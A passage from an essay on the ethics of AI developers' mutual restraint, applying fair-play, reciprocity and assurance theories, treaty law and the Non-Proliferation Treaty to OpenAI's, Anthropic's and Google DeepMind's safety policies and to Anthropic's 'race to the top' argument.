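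Doubts about the remedy are easier to justify, at least for particular limits. A developer could agree with Anthropic about the danger, read Eli Lifland's forecast that the six-week training delay gains only days, and reasonably decline to copy the delay. But Lifland expects much more from a long waiting period, so the same doubt doesn't automatically excuse a developer from observing one. A villager who thinks the fence is too low has a reason to argue for a higher one, and if the others build it, he loses his reason not to help.

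### Lab C in three positions

Suppose A and B keep a fair limit while C trains past it, so that C gets 6 and they get 2 each. Several of the conditions hold whatever C has said or signed. The scheme is mutually beneficial, since each lab would get 5 from joint restraint and 0 without it. Each lab that restrains itself gives up 4. C shares in the gains without contributing, and gets 6 instead of 5 by doing so. The 6 it receives from the other two's restraint is also 2 more than it would give up by doing its part, which meets both Nozick's proposed repair and Cullity's requirement of a net benefit. The three positions differ mainly over consent and acceptance.

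| Question | C signed | C never signed | C never signed and demands that A and B hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did C consent? (Nozick) | Yes | No | No |
| Did C benefit from the others' restraint? (Hart) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did C accept the benefit? (Rawls, Simmons) | Yes, as a willing member | Only if it knows the source and thinks the benefit worth 4 | Probably, if it wants the safety and its demand succeeds |
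| Is the good indispensable? (Klosko) | Yes, if the danger is real and the limit works | The same | The same, but C can hardly deny the danger |
| Could C have declined the good? (Arneson) | No | No | No |
| Does C rely on others to give up what it keeps? (Cullity) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it asks them to |

The signatory has no defence in any of these theories. It agreed, so even Nozick would hold it to the limit, and Simmons thinks that people who have pledged support owe their part whether or not they benefit. If it later doubts the danger, it should say so and withdraw under whatever terms the agreement provides, instead of training past the limit while the others still count on it to comply.

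The acceptance condition protects the non-signatory less than it first seems to. If C accepts the numbers in the example, it would choose joint restraint at 5 over no restraint at 0, so it thinks the good is worth the restraint required of it. It also knows where the good comes from, and it can hardly say that a result it would have chosen was forced on it. By Simmons's own test, then, C has accepted an open benefit and owes its share. The test exempts a sincere doubter, whose numbers come out at −1.3, but not a cynic who agrees that everyone should slow down and hopes to be the exception. Only Nozick's stricter view, which requires consent, exempts them both.

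All this assumes that A and B are holding back under a joint scheme. As of early December 2026, the American developers have no common speed limit in operation, so Meta's refusal in September does not make it a free-rider on one. Song points out that duties of fairness come from cooperation, and that merely receiving a favour does not create them. Anthropic is acting alone, so its 14-day wait gives it no claim on Meta under this principle, however much good the wait does.

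### When the refuser asks for the restraint

Simmons was unsure how anyone could try to get an open benefit, since people receive it whether they want it or not. One way to try is to make an exempting demand. If C campaigns for A and B to hold back, and they do so partly because of the campaign, C has tried to get the lower risk and has succeeded. C can no longer say that its rivals built a scheme around it against its will. Its position is now less like that of Nozick's listener, at home with the windows open, and somewhat more like that of Jones, who went to the well.

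C's position still differs from Jones's. Jones could have avoided his obligation by not taking the water, whereas C would have received the lower risk anyway if A and B had acted without prompting. Wanting a benefit without having to contribute is also different from wanting it enough to contribute. Willie might encourage his neighbours every weekend and still prefer an ugly street to doing any raking himself. C's demand shows that it would like the 3 it gains from each rival's restraint, but not that it would give up 4 of its own.

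C's reasons for its demand reveal more than the demand itself. If C tells A and B that the danger is serious enough for each of them to give up 4, it implies that joint restraint is worth that loss to a lab in their position. It cannot then consistently refuse its own share by claiming that the danger is exaggerated or that slowing down does not help. It would have to show that its position is different, for instance because it would lose more from restraint or gain less.

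C may instead care little about safety and want its rivals to fall behind. Cullity's account suggests how to treat this case. If a fisherman finds treasure in the belly of one of the newly healthy fish, he does not owe the others any more for the clean-up, because they were not working to produce treasure. Similarly, A and B are not holding back in order to give C a commercial lead. If that lead is all C wants, its demand is no evidence that it has accepted the benefit of greater safety, and it can still defend itself by saying that it never sought that benefit. But to say this, C must admit that it did not mean what it told A and B about the danger, which gives them a different and probably more serious complaint.

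Musk's signature on the 2023 pause letter illustrates how little a demand may prove on its own. The pause would have required almost no sacrifice from his new company, so his signature is no evidence that he would have made one to secure it. The letter also produced no pause, so he had no restraint to reciprocate.

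## Duties that depend on others doing their part

A duty of fair play begins only when others have already made a sacrifice, so it gives no developer a reason to go first. In the three-lab example, a lab that restrains itself alone gets −1. According to one old line of thought, it has no duty to accept that loss, because people owe restraint only to those who also restrain themselves.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written into their safety policies some version of the idea that a developer's duties depend on others doing their part. How far this excuses them depends on what they are waiting for others to do.

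### Hobbes on keeping faith alone

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of how duties can depend on others doing their part in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that reason prescribes rules of peaceful living, which he called laws of nature, such as keeping agreements. In chapter 15 he explained that these rules always bind a person's conscience, so everyone must want them to take effect, but do not always bind a person's actions. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would only "make himself a prey to others", and rules meant to preserve life cannot require people to ruin themselves.

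Hobbes adds that a person who has enough security that others will keep the rules towards him, and still breaks them, is seeking war. The excuse for breaking the rules therefore ends once he has that security, and even before then it covers only his conduct. A lab that Hobbes would excuse from slowing down alone must still want a joint slowdown and be ready to join one. A lab that points to its rivals' behaviour while lobbying against any common limit does not meet this requirement.

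In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes allows a party to back out of an agreement if it reasonably suspects that the other will not perform, but only if the suspicion arises from something that happened after they agreed. Fears that it could have had at the outset do not release it. A developer that signs a limit in January cannot back out in June on the grounds that the industry is competitive, because that was already true when it signed.

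### Rawls on assurance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls took up the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between two obstacles to cooperation. In an isolation problem, such as the three-lab example, each person does best by not contributing, whatever the others do. In an assurance problem, people would gladly contribute if they knew that the others would, but they lack assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the others will do their part.

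A small change turns the example into an assurance problem. If a lab that keeps training while the other two hold back loses *d*, through a bad conscience, departing staff or a fine, it gets 6 − *d* instead of 6. When *d* is 2, the lab prefers joint restraint (5) to cheating (4), but when the others refuse, it still prefers refusing too (0) to restraining itself alone (−1).

Suppose a lab thinks there is a probability *p* that both others will restrain themselves, and expects that otherwise neither will. Restraint is then worth 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1, and refusal is worth (6 − *d*)*p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* > 1/*d*. If *d* is 2, the lab must think the others are more likely than not to comply. If *d* is 4, the break-even probability is 25 percent. If *d* is 1 or less, restraint is never the better choice, even if the lab is certain the others will comply.

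Rawls concluded that even well-meaning people need a system of penalties, mainly so that each can trust the rest. An outside evaluator who reports breaches would help AI labs because a lab that expects exposure has a higher *d* and its rivals have grounds for a higher *p*.

He also thought that people have a duty to help set up just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when the burden on them is small. So a lab that lacks the assurance it needs to slow down may still have a duty to take less demanding steps that would create that assurance, such as admitting evaluators or helping to develop ways of verifying a limit. Zuckerberg leaves out this duty when he argues that each lab can look after its own safety.

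### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even purely self-interested people have reason to be trustworthy. He compared two characters. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most given what others are doing, and so refuses to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair joint plan, even when cheating would benefit her more, but only as long as she expects the others to keep to it. Because people can partly see each other's characters, others include her in beneficial arrangements and exclude the straightforward maximiser.

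Gauthier worked out when this pays, and his method carries over to labs that meet in pairs. With the same benefit of 3 and cost of 4, two labs that both hold back get 2 each. If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. Let *r* be the share of labs that are constrained maximisers, *s* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *e* the chance that one of them mistakes an exploiter for a partner. A constrained lab can expect 2*rs* − (1 − *r*)*e* and a straightforward one 3*re*. Constraint pays when

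*s*/*e* > 1 + 1/(2*r*).

If half of the labs are constrained, they must be more than twice as likely to recognise one another as to fall for an exploiter, and if only a quarter are, more than three times as likely. Secrecy about training makes constrained labs more likely both to miss one another and to fall for exploiters, so a lab that sincerely wants a joint limit has a selfish reason to let others see what it is doing.

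Derek Parfit objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Once A and B have held back, C gains by cheating, even if its reputation for honesty helped persuade them to hold back. This seems right, and it means that Gauthier gives a better explanation of why a lab should want to be trustworthy than of why it should keep its word when it could cheat undetected.

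In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson described a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates with conditional partners but exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless. If rival labs behaved this way, a lab that promised to hold back whatever they did would remove their reason to hold back too. This is a reason to attach some condition to restraint that is meant to draw others in, though it does not show which condition.

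### "I will if you will" and its imitations

A developer that is still training at full speed might tell its rivals "I will slow down if you will", "I will not unless everyone does" or "I will not, but you must". These statements sound alike because in each one the developer declines to act now and refers to what others should do.

Anthropic made a conditional offer in September, "I will if you will." Hobbes, Rawls and Gauthier would all accept this as an excuse for waiting. The offer can be tested, because Anthropic loses that excuse if the others start and it does not follow.

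A lab that says "I will not unless everyone does" gives every rival a veto. This is sometimes justified. If each lab that held back lost 7 instead of 4, two such labs would get 6 − 7 = −1 each, while all three would get 9 − 7 = 2 each if they all held back. Waiting for everyone would then be self-protection. When the loss is 4, though, A and B get 2 each even if C refuses, which is better than the 0 they get if nobody acts. They may still object that C gets 6 at their expense or will overtake them, but they need to show that this matters enough to give up the gain. In general, *k* labs that restrain themselves get *kb* − *c* each, so self-protection justifies waiting for the smallest *k* at which *kb* exceeds *c*. A lab that holds out for more partners needs a further reason.

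Reciprocity does not support an exempting demand, in which a developer says "I will not, but you must." If developers A and B owe restraint only to those who restrain themselves, they owe none to C, the developer making this demand. C is asking them to restrain themselves toward someone who won't do the same, which Hobbes thought nobody had to do. C might reply that A and B owe restraint to the public instead. That may be true, but it is a different principle, and on the face of it C owes the public the same restraint. To avoid that duty, C would have to claim that its own case is exceptional.

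### One party's breach as another's defence

International courts have had to decide whether a party can demand compliance with a rule it is breaking. An 1863 treaty required the Netherlands and Belgium to feed their canals near Maastricht through a single intake on the river Meuse. In 1936 the Netherlands complained to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, that a Belgian lock let in water by another route. The Dutch operated a lock that did the same. The court rejected the complaint in June 1937.

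The American judge Manley Hudson agreed in a separate opinion and stated the general rule. When two parties have taken on an identical or reciprocal obligation, a party that persistently fails to perform it should not be able to take advantage of a similar failure by the other. He called this "a principle of such obvious fairness" that an international tribunal should not hesitate to apply it in a proper case.

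The rule is narrow. If C signs a limit, trains past it and then sues A for doing the same, Hudson would reject C's claim, but he would not declare A's conduct lawful. B could still complain if it had kept the limit, and C could regain its claim by ending its own breach. The rule does not bar a developer that never signed, because that developer has broken no obligation. But it usually has no claim to bring, since an agreement normally gives enforceable rights only to its parties.

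The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with the innocent side. Under Article 60, a serious breach of a treaty between two states entitles the other state to suspend or end it. When a treaty has many parties, there are three possible responses:

- The other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all of them.
- A state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
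- Any party except the offender can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position.

The drafters wrote the last of these with disarmament in mind. It would also suit a limit on AI training, because a lab cannot slow its training in relation to one rival but not another. The Convention applies to states, not companies, but a contract among developers could copy its terms.

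A breach can release the other parties only if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. C's late paperwork would not release A and B from a speed limit, but C's training past the limit would, even if C had admitted every auditor. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must also notify the others and normally wait at least three months, so it usually cannot stop complying as soon as it discovers a rival's breach.

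Under paragraph 5, states may not respond to a breach by suspending provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals against them. If one army mistreats prisoners, the other may not do the same, since the prisoners did not commit the breach. An AI agreement could similarly distinguish between limits that mainly protect developers from losing ground to each other and safeguards that protect outsiders, who owe nobody restraint.

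### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, starts from a fixed standard but lets the company loosen it in response to a rival's conduct. OpenAI added this provision when it revised the framework on 15 April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision the next day.

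OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. By June 2026 the company had also published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it said the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach.

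The clause sets fairly strict conditions on reciprocity, since OpenAI cannot invoke it on mere suspicion about a competitor and must announce that it is using it. But the requirement to stay more protective than the offender is weak if the offender has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then drop most of its own and still comply. That leaves the test of overall risk as almost the only constraint, and the test becomes easier to pass as the situation gets worse. When one model already helps people build weapons, a second adds less danger than the first did, and every lab can reason the same way.

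The clause also covers what Article 60 protects. OpenAI's safeguards against biological and cyber misuse exist to protect potential victims, not competitors. A rival's carelessness may make the safeguards less effective, but it does not mean that potential victims have lost any claim to them.

### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic, by contrast, sets out what it will do alone and promises more if its competitors behave well. This arrangement is recent. The 14 May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. But since October 2024 a footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

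On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and made other developers' conduct, which it had addressed in footnotes, part of the policy's structure. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic had previously committed to doing some of what it now recommends to the whole industry. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

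Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" in another. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason resembles Hobbes's, but concerns the public's safety rather than self-preservation. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

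The gap between the columns depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections and expects to meet the industry standard continuously. This is close to the reasoning of paragraph 5, since Anthropic does not wait for its rivals before protecting the victims. The columns diverge once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. For that stage, Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports open to outside review. It recommends that every developer go further and make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could misuse them to cause one.

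An appendix then states when Anthropic will do more because of its position relative to competitors:

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
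| All competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments of that kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise about a lead doesn't require rivals to do anything, because a developer far enough ahead can slow down without falling behind. Copying a single safeguard is a modest form of "I will if you will". The promise in the middle row is a form of "I will not unless everyone does", where "everyone" means only the developers near the frontier.

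Anthropic promises no delay in the case between these two, where several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no significant lead, and not all of its competitors are safe. Amodei has remarked that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that this case is the most likely. The evidence must also be "clear" or "strong", and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Doubt about a rival therefore counts against delay, whereas under OpenAI's clause it leaves the stricter requirement in place.

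The question of whether Anthropic owes a delay under the appendix is no longer remote. A "highly capable" model is one past the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic redefined in April and again in July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met that threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If a highly capable model is imminent, the answer depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

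Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused Anthropic in October of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises Amodei's reply as defending the change on grounds of flexibility. Calvin is right that the company now promises less. But Anthropic changed its policy openly and before the situation it feared had come about, which is better than keeping a strict promise only until it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic has also set conditions for going ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway. It must explain the comparison in a published report and get explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company.

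A company with a conditional policy can still do more than the policy requires. Since 2 April, Anthropic's policy has made clear that the company may pause even where the appendix does not apply. When Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in late October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the documents to mean that it would not slow down alone. A month later it announced its training delay and 14-day wait, and it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic took these steps without waiting for a rival. But they were voluntary, and a competitor that wants assurance about next year will look at what Anthropic has bound itself to do.

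### Google DeepMind's broader condition

Google DeepMind's condition was the vaguest of the three. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, was updated on 4 February 2025. The updated version described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer applies them. It also warned that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In an accompanying post, Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that collaboration would lead to "common standards and best practices".

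That reasoning is sound for some measures, such as guarding a model against theft, which achieves little if thieves can take an equally capable model from another company. The reasoning is much less convincing for a safeguard that prevents a company's own model from harming its users. Google also did not specify how many rivals had to act, what evidence it would accept, or whether it would tell anyone that it was relying on the condition.

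Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and again on 17 April 2026. The company describes the current protocols as "our current understanding of and approach for" dealing with severe risks, which leaves Google room to change them for any reason. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the latest version better overall but still dependent on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Under such a policy, a rival would struggle to learn what it had to do to secure Google's restraint.

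### Contracts that bind only when enough have signed

If three labs each promise to meet a standard once the other two have shown that they meet it, all three can keep their promises forever without doing anything. Under an assurance contract, each party promises to do its part, and the promise takes effect only when enough others have signed. This avoids the deadlock because the promise depends on signatures, which anyone can observe, rather than on conduct. Crowdfunding sites use the same device when they charge donors only if a project reaches its target.

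The required number of signatures makes a great difference. Assuming that labs keep a contract once it binds them, lab C faces these payoffs:

| Other labs that sign | C signs, three signatures needed | C stays out, three needed | C signs, two needed | C stays out, two needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

If the contract takes effect only when all three labs sign, C never loses by signing and gains 5 if the others sign. It cannot end up complying alone, with a payoff of −1, so it cannot justify refusing by saying it is too risky to go first. If it still refuses, it needs another reason, such as that the limit is useless or that its rivals would cheat. Requiring all three signatures also gives each lab a veto. Lowering the threshold to two removes that veto but tempts each lab to free-ride, because it does best when the other two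 sign and it does not.

Even after the contract becomes binding, a lab still gains 1 by secretly training past the limit, so the contract needs inspections and a penalty that takes more than 1, on average, from a lab that cheats. American companies would also have to make sure their promises comply with competition law.

A party that wants credit for restraint without having to exercise it can insist on a threshold that will never be met. It might require the signature of every developer in the world, including one that has already refused, or proof of compliance that no inspector could supply. A threshold that is too strict can block an agreement whatever the parties' motives. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.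 The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed only 55 parties, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. An AI agreement could likewise base its threshold on shares of computing power instead of the number of companies, so that one refusal would not block it.

The promised action must also be definite, and OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, does not yet set a limit that rivals could sign. Its limits would evolve, but a limit can evolve and still bind at any given time. Downes (2026), a commentary of the same title by a Canadian writer on learning technology, is therefore too harsh on a first outline when it dismisses the evolving limits as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". A developer that means "I will if you will"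 can prove it by signing a contract with a definite limit and the lowest threshold at which joint restraint would leave it better off.

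## The claim to be an exception

A developer makes an exempting demand when it asks its rivals to keep a limit it does not keep itself. Its best defence is that its own case differs in a way that matters, so the same rule should not bind them all equally. Drivers accept this reasoning when an ambulance carrying a patient goes through a red light while they still have to stop. A developer might say that it is more careful than its rivals, that it works in a democracy while they answer to an authoritarian state, or that it is too far behind to do much harm.

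Anyone can claim to be special, so the claim needs a test. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, considers which countries, if any, may hold nuclear weapons, and points out that decent societies often let some people handle dangerous things and forbid others. Only licensed doctors may prescribe morphine, for example. Bass thinks people could complain if such a rule were arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, but not if it reasonably aimed at public safety. The doctor and the ambulance suggest four conditions for a justified exception:

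1. The reason is general. It describes a kind of case, such as a vehicle on an emergency call, and names nobody.
2. Others can invoke it on the same facts. A second ambulance may go through the light too.
3. Someone other than the claimant verifies the facts. Doctors do not license themselves.
4. The exception lapses when the facts change. An ambulance driver going home for lunch waits at the light.

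A reason can be worded generally and still fail the second condition. A rule that exempts "any company that released a leading model before 2024" names no company, but no newcomer can qualify.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent for an unequal safety agreement has this defect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, and it now has 191 parties. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if the country exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Their duties differ from everyone else's, as Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explains:

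| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May keep them, but may not pass them on | May not acquire them |
| Inspections | Voluntary, at a tiny fraction of their facilities | Compulsory, at all their nuclear facilities |
| Who monitors the main promise | No institution monitors disarmament | The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors non-proliferation |

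In return for giving up the weapons, the other parties got help with peaceful nuclear technology and, in Article VI, an undertaking by all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, with no deadline. France, which already had the bomb and stood to gain from the arrangement, objected to it before it was final. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a note in which the French embassy in Washington complained that the draft did nothing for disarmament and that it "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest.

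The American political scientist Joseph Nye defended the treaty's inequality in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985). Rawls had asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their position in society. Nye asked what rules governments would choose for nuclear weapons if they did not know which country they would govern. They might want equality, but that would mean allowing the weapons either to every country or to none. Complete disarmament was not achievable soon, and letting every country arm itself would create many more chances of war or accident. Nye concluded that governments in this position could accept a world where only a few states had the weapons, as long as those few took on special obligations.

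Nye described such obligations the next year in his book *Nuclear Ethics*. *Kantian nonideal theory and nuclear proliferation* (Doyle, 2010) lists the book's five maxims, which include using the weapons only for self-defence, reducing the near-term risk of nuclear war and relying on the weapons less over time. Nye held to much of this view for the rest of his life. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he still called abolition a worthy long-term goal that was unlikely in the short term.

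Lee (1995) argues in *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Entitlement* that the other countries may not have consented to the inequality by signing the treaty. They may have understood it in a stricter sense, and so never agreed to the looser one.

The main reply to Nye is that the nuclear states did not keep their side of the bargain. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously affirmed the duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. In 2000 the five nuclear states agreed to thirteen practical steps, but in 2005 the United States and others refused to acknowledge them as an obligation. Tannenwald accepts that the United States and Russia have made deep cuts from their Cold War peaks. But the Obama administration committed large sums to modernising the American arsenal while it was ratifying a modest new treaty with Russia. She argues that unequal rules can be legitimate if the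 inequality has a principled basis and is temporary. The date when it ends "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". Many non-nuclear states now think that a treaty meant to lead to disarmament has become a way of managing the status quo for the benefit of the five.

Some conservative critics call this complaint a cynical excuse for countries that want the bomb. Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* says that people argue about nuclear weapons in moral terms far more than they did about earlier military technologies. Tannenwald answers that countries with no interest in the bomb make the same complaint. They have also acted on it by refusing stricter inspections that would fall mostly on them.

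Nye's reasoning passes the first condition, because it favours whatever distribution of weapons makes everyone safer, without naming any country. The treaty does worse, because a country as careful as Britain cannot join the five now that the treaty's cut-off date has passed. Similar cases are not always treated alike either. The United States let Japan enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, but would not agree when South Korea wanted to do the same. No institution monitors disarmament, and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 without setting a date for the inequality to end. Nye saw the difficulty of judging one's own side, and in an earlier article, *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime*, he warned readers that he had been responsible for much of the American policy he was discussing.

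Yet the treaty has lasted for more than half a century. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Most countries are safer when their neighbours do not have the bomb, so they have a reason to stay in the treaty even if they resent it. An unequal AI agreement might survive for the same reason, but its weaker parties would probably resist stricter terms, as the non-nuclear states have.

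### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic has the best-developed argument for keeping a careful developer in front. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", by which he means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using something like market forces to spread them. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei describes several ways this happens. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Detailed public accounts of the risks help society oversee the industry. And researchers want to work for a responsible company. When a recruit joins because of a good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes exert similar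 pressure.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in leading the field. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

In October, responding to Nathan Calvin's criticism of Anthropic, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer. The clearest example is the delayed release of Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partners that work on defending computer systems. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

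The list also includes:

- safeguards against biological weapons that are strict enough for rivals to use them as a selling point against Anthropic;
- support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular;
- a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control;
- a clash with the US Department of War;
- a gift of 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, agrees that these decisions had a substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

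The Mythos delay also shows why it can matter who is in front, since only a developer with a lead can postpone the day when a new ability becomes widely available. If the runner-up holds back a model while the leader is selling a better one, the delay protects hardly anyone. Some of Anthropic's critics accept part of the case for its strategy. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks that Anthropic's models are less misaligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's, that commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

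Calvin's list of what Anthropic does with its position includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. That fairly answers a charge of hypocrisy, but it does not settle whether the race to the top makes the world safer, because the same spending both gives the company its influence and shortens the time everyone has to prepare.

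In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces its rivals to join both races. He thinks even the best current safety practices are inadequate, which would make this a poor trade. He adds that a company can set an example from second place or joint first. Amodei himself writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. After the White House Accord, though, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin objected, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled it better.

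Shaya Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) gives the company much credit for its sacrifices and does not doubt Amodei's sincerity. He worries about how the belief in Anthropic's greater virtue affects its judgment. If Anthropic is in the race because it does not trust anyone else to lead, it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, since their good behavior would make its own speed harder to justify.

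Zarkesh sees this in how the company's aims have changed. At first it was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and now it considers it desirable to push progress towards self-improving AI. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* gave some older, second-hand support for this account, recalling an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not lead it, to avoid speeding up the race.

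In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, who also used to work at Anthropic, goes further. He thinks the organisation seeks as much power as it can get while still seeing itself as good, or at least as better than OpenAI. He accepts that many of its employees sincerely want to do good and that it has made serious sacrifices. But his theory is hard to test, since he would also expect sacrifices from a company that cares about its self-image. Zarkesh's version is more useful because it predicts something observable. A company with the bias he describes would keep finding good reasons to reject limits that threatened its lead.

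The race to the top can meet the first condition of the test, because "the most careful developer should lead" is a general reason. The second condition would require Anthropic to give way if another developer became more careful, which could happen. OpenAI has halted training twice, and it recently published its models' perplexity scores, which Zarkesh says are among the most closely guarded information at frontier labs. It had no assurance that anyone would do the same. If such acts earn a developer the right to lead, OpenAI can start to build its own claim.

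The argument is weaker on the other two conditions. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who could in principle compare its practices with those of other companies, but nobody has the job of ranking developers by how careful they are. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment, and Zarkesh complains that it is badly placed to do so.

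The race-to-the-top argument also gives little support to exempting a careful lab from a limit that everyone else keeps. Suppose lab C is the most careful of three labs. If C alone ignores the limit, labs A and B get 2 each, instead of the 5 each they would get if all three kept it. To make up the difference, C's leadership would have to bring each of them an extra benefit worth at least 3 that C could not provide while keeping the limit. But C could provide most of that benefit within the limit, because if all three labs slow down together, C can still stay in front, publish its research and attract the best recruits. The argument does give a careful lab a reason not to slow down alone and fall behind.

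Anthropic has not asked for an exception, since the law that Amodei proposes would bind it too. But Nate Soares, a prominent critic of the race to build superintelligence, thinks a developer that claims to be the exception should also work harder than anyone to make the exception unnecessary. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident, however, that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

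### The lead of democratic countries

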